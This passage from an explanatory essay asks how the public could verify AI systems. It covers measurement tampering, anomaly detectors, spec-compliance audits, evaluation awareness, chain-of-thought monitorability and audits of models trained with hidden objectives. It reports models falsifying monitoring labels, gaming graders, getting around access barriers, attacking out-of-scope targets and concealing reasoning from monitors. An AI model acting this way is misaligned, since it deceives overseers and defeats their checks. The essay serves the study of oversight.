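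Regulators can shorten the wait by counting more common harms. By the same formula, 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough, or 1.6 million without a reported crash. They can also allow limited use and keep counting, as Kalra and Paddock advise. Companies have since gathered much more road evidence by running driverless taxis commercially. Both approaches are reasonable, but counting minor crashes helps estimate the risk of deaths only if the two are correlated. A car that brakes too sharply might have many minor crashes but cause very few deaths.

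Cars are also a favourable case, because a fleet can drive millions of similar miles and one crash does limited damage. Suppose the city wants 95% confidence that the chance of its whole dispatch service collapsing in any year is below one in a thousand. It would need about 3,000 years of operation without a collapse. If sixty cities used the system, that would take fifty years, and even this is optimistic, because all sixty copies could fail in the same heatwave. The count would restart after a substantial update or a new power, such as grading calls.

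### Better than what?

Showing that a system caused a good result also requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The American road death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and had fallen 37% by 2013. Kalra and Paddock credit much of the decline to better vehicle design. If the government had put an AI system in charge of road safety in 1994 and compared the figures before and after, it could have credited the system with the lives that better cars saved. Differences in record-keeping also distort comparisons. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries and 60% of crashes go unreported, so a fleet that logs every minor collision would look less safe than it is when compared with human drivers.

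A comparison group would largely separate the system's effect from other causes. The city could draw lots to decide which districts use the system and leave human dispatchers in charge of the others. New defibrillators or a bad flu season would affect both groups, and any difference too large to be chance would be due to the system. Trials like this are the best argument for judging systems by results. In medicine, they have often shown that a drug works before anyone knew how.

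The two groups of districts must not affect each other, however. If the system cuts its own response times by borrowing crews from the districts under human control, those districts get worse, which makes the system look even more successful in the trial. Randomising whole cities would prevent this, but it takes more cities and more time.

Once an AI system runs a whole country's taxes, hospitals and police, no controlled trial can compare outcomes there with and without it. The public could look at earlier decades or other countries, but these differ in many ways besides the system. It could also ask for a forecast of what would have happened otherwise, but the best forecaster might be the system being checked. A country could introduce the system region by region, which would provide a comparison until the last region joined. Keeping one region out permanently would preserve the comparison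 but deny that region any benefits.

Some harms also show up in measured outcomes too late. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe workers who are paid for output and neglect the machine they use. The neglect doesn't show in the employer's accounts, because accountants usually write down a machine's value on a fixed schedule whatever its condition. A dispatch system could similarly put crews on double shifts, which would improve response times for a few years until the experienced crews left. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, contractors who own their machines have a reason to look after them. The city could imitate this by holding back part of the developer's fee for ten years, although this would give the incentive to the company, not the system.

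Outcome monitoring is useful because people can correct the problems it reveals. If the city closes its school for human dispatchers after five good years, it may have nobody to take over in a bad sixth year. A public could limit an AI system to decisions that people can reverse before any harm would appear, but it would then lose the system's help with decisions such as where to build hospitals.

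### When the system can reach the instruments

In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the case in a footnote, but the rest of their argument is about people spending more time on what is measured. By giving out the answers, the teacher stopped the test from measuring what her students knew.

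In *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure", the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a society might drift into something similar. Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies against any goal that is easy to measure over a short period, such as fewer reported crimes, but it helps much less with goals that are hard to measure, such as actually preventing crime. At first people notice when the measure and the goal diverge, and they improve the measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people need machines to detect the divergence too, and those machines also learn by trial and error against something measurable. Christiano thought there might never be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. He still expected that people would probably avoid catastrophe.

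*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) made the problem precise with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches for sequences whose predicted video looks good to human judges. Many of these sequences are too complicated for the judges to follow, and some look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera.

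Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors, but they don't want to depend on this because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also think it is a bad sign if people must keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They are instead looking for a way to get information out of the predictor. To predict correctly that a tampered camera will show a diamond, the predictor must in some form contain the information that somebody will tamper with the camera.

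The obvious method is to add a "reporter", a part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on easy cases, where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully on hard ones. But two kinds of reporter would give the right answer in every easy case. One translates what the predictor contains into human terms. The other works out what a human would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a human, and nobody can supply correct answers for those cases. If the people who label the easy cases make any mistakes, training will favour the second reporter, because it reproduces them.

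*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides a way to score methods for detecting when an AI system has manipulated several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. One of its four datasets consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault, and three checks then test whether the vault still holds a diamond. In some programs the diamond is gone, but a hard rock passes the hardness check and altered code passes the other two. A detector can learn from simple programs, where the checks are always right, and must then tell real successes from fake ones among harder programs. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods tested in the paper beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but did worse than a model trained on the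 true answers.

### Detecting tampering since 2025

Progress since then has been uneven. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained another. They then tried to detect the shortcut from unusual internal activity. The same detector averaged 0.94 on one model and 0.79 on the other, and no detector worked across all the models and tasks. Detection also became harder on most tasks when the researchers varied the names, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly been responding to a name. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may suit low-stakes uses.

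*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model produced a given output by the same internal process as a set of trusted examples. The method makes many small random changes to the model's parameters and measures how its error changes on the output and on the examples. If the same process produced them all, the errors should rise and fall together. On language models with backdoors, meaning behaviour that an attacker has trained in and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, the method scored 0.98 or more. It worked even on models trained to disguise their internal activity. However, a planted backdoor is only a stand-in for tampering that a system has devised itself, and the method requires access to the model's parameters (white-box access).

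Questioning can also reveal what information a model contains. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information, such as the user's sex, while denying that they had it. The most effective way to uncover it was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. An auditor can do this without seeing inside the model if the developer's interface allows it.

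The city could also check its measurements against one another. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses the fact that a real change in one quantity affects others that depend on it, while a faulty reading does not. If crews are arriving sooner, more cardiac patients should reach hospital alive, but if only the recorded times have improved, the hospital figures should not change. This check takes little work and needs no access to the model, but it fails if the system can also influence the hospital figures.

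Other AI systems are less promising as inspectors without special preparation. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI agents analysed datasets that researchers had deliberately falsified and flagged the falsification in only 6% of 450 runs. When they noticed something odd, they tended to blame a mistake in method. AI inspectors may also falsify their findings, since Anthropic, an AI company, reported in July 2026 that leading models from several developers had in some cases falsified labels used to monitor AI. Tampering can also accumulate. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that if an agent is allowed to rewrite the code that runs and scores it, later versions inherit any tampering.

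Nobody has solved the vault problem. Research Anthropic published in August 2026 still lists eliciting latent knowledge among tasks that are hard to supervise. The Alignment Research Center is now trying to explain the mechanisms by which networks produce their behaviour and to use those explanations to detect misalignment. Its executive director calls this "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

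### Why a more capable system makes this worse

A larger capability gap does not change the number of miles the rare-event formula requires, and a randomised trial works equally well on a system that nobody understands. A larger gap does increase the pressure on indicators, but people who still receive accurate figures can notice a loss and start measuring it. Tampering undermines longer trials, comparison groups and extra indicators at once, because all three depend on instrument readings.

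As a system becomes more capable, tampering also becomes more attractive compared with honest work. Christiano observed that the world limits what a system can achieve much more than it limits what the system can feed to the sensors. A weak dispatch system that tried to falsify arrival times would probably leave obvious gaps in the log. A much stronger one could keep every record consistent, but it would still need several minutes to get a crew up twenty floors.

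Christiano argues that we can expect some warning before an AI system corrupts a sensor, because most ways of doing so pass through intermediate stages that leave hints. A weaker AI system could learn to recognise these stages and give them lower scores. He expects this to fail eventually, but quite late. Stronger models may also be easier to interpret in one respect. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites research in which larger models were better at estimating whether their own answers were correct.

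Even so, the city would need to know that its detector works on the plans it most needs to catch. Detectors like those of Roger and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues learn what is normal from examples people trust. As a system becomes more capable, people understand a smaller share of its plans well enough to include them among those examples. Testers can measure how well a detector catches tampering they planted themselves, but they can only plant tricks they can think of.

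## Tests of whether models follow their written principles

Companies that make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish documents describing how those models should behave. Two of the companies have asked the public to help write one. A tester can compare a model's answers with its document without seeing inside the model or waiting years for accidents to accumulate. This tests the model's behavior but doesn't reveal what goal it has learned.

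### Two documents the public helped to write

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried writing one from public votes. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. After they removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, 275 proposals remained.

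To choose among these, the researchers sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns. They estimated the share of each group that would agree with a statement and multiplied the two shares. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.76, while one supported by 100% and 70% scores 0.70. The formula makes it harder for a large group to impose a rule that a smaller one dislikes. The researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72 because this gave the new constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

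The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing answers, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, a model applies these instructions to pairs of answers, and its choices supply the training signal. The researchers could not convert every proposal. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because no change to a constitution would enable a chatbot to do so.

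"Collective Constitutional AI" compares two models that differ only in the constitutions used to train them, one based on the public's votes and the other written by Anthropic. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and was about as good at language and mathematics. Asked whether the moon landing was a fake, the public model explained the scientific consensus that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

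These comparisons show that the constitution changed the model, but not that the model follows it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of adherence. About half the concepts appeared in both documents, and a principle that both models learned can't show up as a difference between them. The closest they came to testing adherence was quoting principles found only in the public constitution to both models. The public model tended to agree with these principles and the other model did not, but a model can agree with a principle and still violate it.

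How closely a model's answers match the public's opinions can be a misleading indicator of whether it follows the public's rules. On a test built from opinion surveys, a model trained on the public's rules gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give opinions, which is arguably what a public that voted for impartiality had asked for.

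They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's own approach in *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), arguing that the document does not fully specify the model's behaviour if the model settles such conflicts. Testers can't mark an answer wrong if the document doesn't specify the right one. *C3AI* (February 2025) still called it an open question how far a model trained in this way follows any particular principle.

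OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is its Model Spec, which it describes as a public reference for understanding and criticising its approach. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on how the company's models should behave. Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. They ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people's values differ, and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

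Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some and rejected or postponed others. The participants were consulted, but nobody asked them afterward whether the final proposals were what they had meant.

The 80% figure compares people's preferences with one model's reading of the Model Spec, so it doesn't measure whether ChatGPT follows the document. OpenAI notes that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced that reading, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the document. OpenAI tests adherence separately. In February 2025 it reported preliminary results in which its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024, though it still saw "significant room for growth".

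### Holding a model to its developer's document

Two months later, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, although the Model Spec tells it not to flatter users. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) cites this episode as a reason for outsiders to run their own tests, and reports what it describes as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' published guidelines.

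The researchers first divided each document into statements: 46 for OpenAI, 49 for Anthropic and 23 for Google. For each statement, a language model called the test maker proposed situations where the statement would apply and wrote matching prompts. To test the Model Spec's principle of rational optimism, for instance, the test maker might write a message from a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement. A judge model gave scores from 1 to 5, which guided the next round of prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, spread evenly across the scores, and checked a small random sample by hand. They put the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers. A judge model then read each answer alongside the statement, with examples of compliance and non-compliance, and returned a verdict of true or false.

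Their main measure, three-way consistency, uses a developer's own model both to answer the prompts and to judge the answers. This is a deliberately low bar, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's document when the developer's own model is the judge. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, so even the best failed almost one test in five.

A failure shows a mismatch between the document, the model and the judge, but not which of them is at fault. A pass is harder to interpret, because a model that has misread a principle may misread it again when it acts as the judge. For example, if training has led it to treat flattery as encouragement, it will flatter a student and then approve the answer. Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of judges from three developers and got similar scores, which makes this problem less worrying, although all three judges could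 share a mistake.

The scores are a poor basis for ranking developers. Each developer was tested against a different document, and Google's was a set of rules from 2022 for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, so Gemini's low score doesn't show that Google broke a promise about Gemini. The scores also don't estimate how often models break their rules in daily use, since the researchers chose prompts that would draw out both good and bad answers. Anthropic gives a similar warning about the frequencies in some of its own audits, which search for interesting failures. The test also used only 20 prompts per statement, which is very few. Even if a model followed a rule in all 20 answers to randomly chosen prompts, the formula for rare failures would give 95% confidence only that it breaks that rule less than about 14% of the time.

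The most instructive failures came from a statement in the Model Spec that required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. When a prompt described an emergency, several models gave instructions for CPR, and the judges marked them down for doing so. Anyone who saw only the scores would think that the models ignored people in danger. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording, which has the same kind of fault as the imaginary city's eight-minute target for ambulances. Finding such faults is one of the better uses of these tests. But if a developer had trained models on the judges' verdicts, they would have learned to withhold the instructions.

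Compliance was much easier to judge for the rule that a refusal should usually be a single sentence with no preaching. GPT models mostly complied, and the other models mostly did not. Unfortunately, a public will probably care more about the rules that are hard to judge.

Later tests are longer and more demanding. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026) breaks Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable requirements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then pressures models over several turns of conversation. This is closer to real use than a single prompt, since a user who dislikes an answer can keep pushing. OpenAI released its own Model Spec tests and their data the same year, according to the references in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). That paper uses language models to look for contradictions in model specifications.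 A model can't fully comply with two contradictory clauses, so this kind of check should come before testing the model.

Developers also test behavior that their documents imply but do not state. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the new model, describes simulated office tasks in which the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied message. The older GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built this test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have learned the answers to it. Astra's lower rate is therefore better evidence that the training carried over to new situations than a good score on familiar questions would be.

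### When a model recognises the test

All these scores are less informative if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, as some diesel cars did when they detected an emissions test. Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows why a tester can't rule this out from test behaviour alone, but not how often real models notice they are being tested. Evaluators now estimate this by searching the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

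Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At a high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6% at the maximum setting. In one scenario, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo told OpenAI that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Astra often showed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

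The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has seen even higher figures. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Such figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared with one another. They also don't show how often a model recognises a test or whether that changes its behaviour, since it may recognise a test without writing about it, or write about it and behave as it would have anyway.

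One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic did this with Petri, a tool in which one AI system stages conversations to test another. The company rewrote the opening scenarios by hand and added a classifier that scores how realistic a conversation looks. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%. Most of the models tested misbehaved about as often as before. This is mildly reassuring, because if awareness had been suppressing a lot of bad behaviour, cutting it nearly in half should have brought some of that behaviour out. But awareness could still be suppressing misbehaviour in the conversations that models recognised as tests.

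OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own employees. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, with another model simulating the responses of any software they used. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. To check whether this awareness explained Astra's lower count, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of it, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

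This correction removes only the awareness that appears in the written reasoning, so OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real ending from pairs of one real and one simulated ending. It picked Astra's simulated ending 42.6% of the time, impressively close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. If Astra could tell simulated work from real work as well as that judge, guessing correctly 57.4% of the time, and had no better information than that accuracy implies, Santos-Grueiro's formula would allow its behaviour to differ between the two by up to 18 percentage points. This is a worst case, not a forecast, but Astra's rate of serious flags was 0.063%, and a limit that loose can't help to establish that the true rate is equally low.

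Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse as well as better. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, it often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the result is weak evidence of what it would do outside a test. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card. Prohibiting internet access more explicitly in the instructions reduced the attacks to 2 of 500 runs.

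How much this damages a good test record depends on how often the model recognises a test without writing that it has. If Astra recognised only the tests it wrote about recognising, it didn't know it was being tested in roughly half of Apollo's tests at the maximum setting. But its written reasoning can't show how many of those it also recognised.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Researchers can count mentions of tests in a model's written reasoning, which they call the chain of thought. The reasoning may also show why a model did something, which its actions often leave unclear. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly at safety research. From the outside this looks like a lack of ability, but the reasoning might reveal the intention. AISI uses "monitorability" for how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. People can judge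 this from the system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026).

Asking a model about its behaviour is a poor substitute for testing it. In July 2026 AISI published a study of models that cheated on its tests of hacking ability, in one case by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. When the researchers later asked the models about such behaviour, the models described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The models often said the actions were permitted, and they rarely flagged the cheating in their reasoning.

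Researchers measure how much a model's reasoning reveals by giving the reasoning, without the final answer, to a second model called the monitor. If the reasoning describes what the model is doing, the monitor will detect it easily. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six tests of this kind. In one, the researchers add a hint to a science question, and the monitor must judge whether the hint influenced the answer. In another, they give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

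In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to map how this kind of oversight might degrade. Seven months later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported measurements showing that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

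The largest change is in how much a model can work out without writing anything down. AISI measured this with mathematics problems, rating each by how long a strong competition student would need. According to 凤凰网, Astra solved problems without written working that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier had reached about 6. A separate estimate on a wider range of tasks agrees fairly well. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. Its authors had used data up to April 2026 to predict 30 minutes for the end of the decade.

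AISI found that recent models, when told to leave something out of their reasoning, did so more often than older ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This finding applies only to models given explicit instructions, and AISI has no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that one measure of how well models control what they write rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. AISI also found that recent models more often avoided detection by monitors that could see only their actions.

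In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues examined what affects unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning at different stages of building a model. Unwritten reasoning improved as the base model, the network before any training in how to behave, became better at predicting text. It also improved with some changes to the network's design. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over written reasoning. The link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning matters a great deal for the capability gap, because better prediction is a large part of what makes a model more capable, and developers can't simply give it up. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

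They rightly call both measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can hide things from its reasoning does not necessarily do so. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship between them depended on the task and on which test the researchers used. For Astra, however, OpenAI also measured monitorability directly and found a substantial decrease. Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to contain evidence of its own misbehaviour. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

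Monitoring written reasoning still works best on tasks too long or complicated for a model to do without writing. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary text on another subject. A dispatch system biased towards one district could probably choose the wrong ambulance without writing out any reasoning, but a scheme to falsify a year of hospital records would presumably take a good deal of written planning. As models get better at reasoning without writing, they will be able to carry out more schemes that leave no written reasoning to monitor.

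What remains is mostly visible only to the developer. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared what the companies let customers and regulators see, reports that OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning and that Anthropic's newest models omit the reasoning by default. The Stack, another technology news site, reported that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks during AISI's tests of Astra. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the raw reasoning was "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret".

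*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes indicators that would let people follow this decline. It treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and gives each condition its own indicator. If several indicators worsen together, the earliest failed condition in the chain is where monitoring first failed. If such figures were published, the public could at least judge how much to trust a clean monitoring record. OpenAI expects that if future models decline as Astra did, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is now investigating methods that examine activity inside the network instead.

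## Experiments that look for the objective behind the behaviour

Methods for examining the activity inside a network are hard to check because nobody knows for certain what objective an ordinary model has learned. Researchers get round this by training a model to have an objective they chose, then asking auditors who don't know the objective to find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists breed for study.

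### A model that tries to please its graders

Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues compare detecting a hidden objective to catching a corporate spy, who does good work while secretly pursuing other goals. They say a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. They therefore had to show that their model did more than repeat what training had rewarded.

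The planted objective concerned reward models, programs that imitate human ratings and supply the training signal for many chatbots. The researchers wanted a model that would do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even if it had information that users wouldn't like the result. They invented 52 biases for reward models. For example, reward models supposedly scored recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it was unsuitable, and scored answers lower for advising users to see a doctor. An AI model wrote documents in which a fictional Oxford study reported the biases, and the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further on those documents. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and left out the other five.

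The five left-out biases tested whether the model had learned more than 47 separate habits. It exploited these five much more often than it had before, which would not be expected if it had learned only those habits. It also adopted biases described in its prompt. When one of several news articles in a prompt reported that graders liked blocks of code, the model tended to include one in its answer to a question about a different article. It did this less often when the article said that some other group, such as mathematicians, liked blocks of code.

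To make the audit difficult, the researchers also trained the model not to reveal its objective. One of the 47 biases was that graders severely punish any admission that grading errors affect a model's behaviour, and part of the training used prompts designed to elicit such an admission.

### Four teams of auditors

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. To succeed, a team had to trace the model's behaviour to its knowledge of grader biases and identify more than 90% of them.

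| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parameters and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Parameters and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Parameters and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Queries only | More than 70 | No |

Three teams succeeded, all by finding the invented documents, which made up about one in 10,000 of the training texts they had received. Team 3 got its clues by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting the model continue, the technique that worked best for Cywiński and colleagues. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms.

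Team 4 had roughly the access of an outside auditor and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The model would describe the Oxford study and list all 52 biases if asked about the study by name, but the team had no reason to ask. The team also couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each odd habit into the model directly. The other teams could rule this out for many of the habits, because the training data contained no examples of them.

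### What sparse autoencoders added

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct each list by combining a few items from a very large dictionary. These items are called features, and the version that Marks and colleagues studied after the game had a million. Since only a few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can name. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the training texts that activate it most strongly.

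Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the autoencoder features it activated. One feature was most active on the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later put the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks texts by closeness in meaning, and one of the invented documents came twentieth. The search used a small separate model, not the one under audit. The autoencoder may therefore only have matched a sentence about AI behaviour to documents about AI behaviour, rather than revealing knowledge hidden in the audited model.

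The autoencoder did better than search when the auditors started from an example of the behaviour. Searching with a transcript in which the model had put chocolate into a recipe usually failed, because such a transcript has little in common with a study of AI graders. The autoencoder still showed a feature for grader biases. That feature was also active in 96% of a sample of ordinary chats, at the marker that opens the model's turn. This is better evidence that the model used its information about graders in everyday answers, although the researchers thought of this explanation only after noticing the pattern.

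### A second audit without the training data

The invented documents made the game easier than a real audit, because a model's objective might come from millions of texts, none of which states it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another audit of the same model, in which the auditor did not have those documents. The paper's tool consists of two networks that both start as copies of the audited model. One turns a list of activations into a short passage of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the passage alone. The researchers train them together to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible.

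In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI agent acting as the auditor found the model's motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in under 3% with other tools. An auditor can therefore succeed without the training data, though this one usually failed. Sparse autoencoders trained on general text did not reliably help. They produced features for individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but none for the general idea of grader bias.

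When the agent could search the early training data, which contained the invented documents, ordinary search worked well and the new tool added nothing. The agent did worse when it also had data from later stages of training, because it assumed the fault had arisen there and spent most of its time searching that data.

The passages can also be false. Training rewards a passage for containing enough information to rebuild the activations, but this doesn't stop it from also containing invented details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that when claims were altered one at a time, the rebuilt activations detectably depended on only about 2% of the prominent specific claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on broad themes rather than specific claims, especially themes that recur across neighbouring words, and confirming them by other means.

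In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. They also found that longer training made the passages less useful for some purposes even while the rebuilt activations kept getting more accurate, which seems to be an example of Goodhart's law.

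In one of their tests, a model given a misleading hint answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, and a judge had to decide from the passage whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the tool helped much, which is their most worrying result for anyone trying to establish a model's aim. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. If they are right, the tool can reveal more about what a model is processing now than about its objective.

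The tool is more useful for detecting evaluation awareness that a model doesn't write down. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do something destructive while coding, the passages showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and under 1% in real conversations. These figures are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises a test. In a scenario about blackmail, the passages showed less awareness than the model's written reasoning.

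### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Results from one planted objective might not apply to others, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and scepticism about AI regulation, and trained four models to have each one, each in a different way. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

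The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every attempt with ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, another AI model writes the openings of many pieces of plain text, the audited model continues them, and the agent reads the results.

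A real auditor would have to work out which of the ten guesses was right. Every model in the set also had something to find, so the figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one. A city would want to know that before rejecting a dispatch system the agent had flagged.

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. One of these tools adjusts a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. The agent succeeded only 22.3% of the time with this tool, because the adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

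Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit. The technique behind the best tool did no better than ordinary conversation when the agent had to write the text openings itself, and in two-thirds of those attempts the agent never used the technique. Agents also failed to see what their evidence implied. One of the models being audited cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. More capable agents may well make better use of the same tools.

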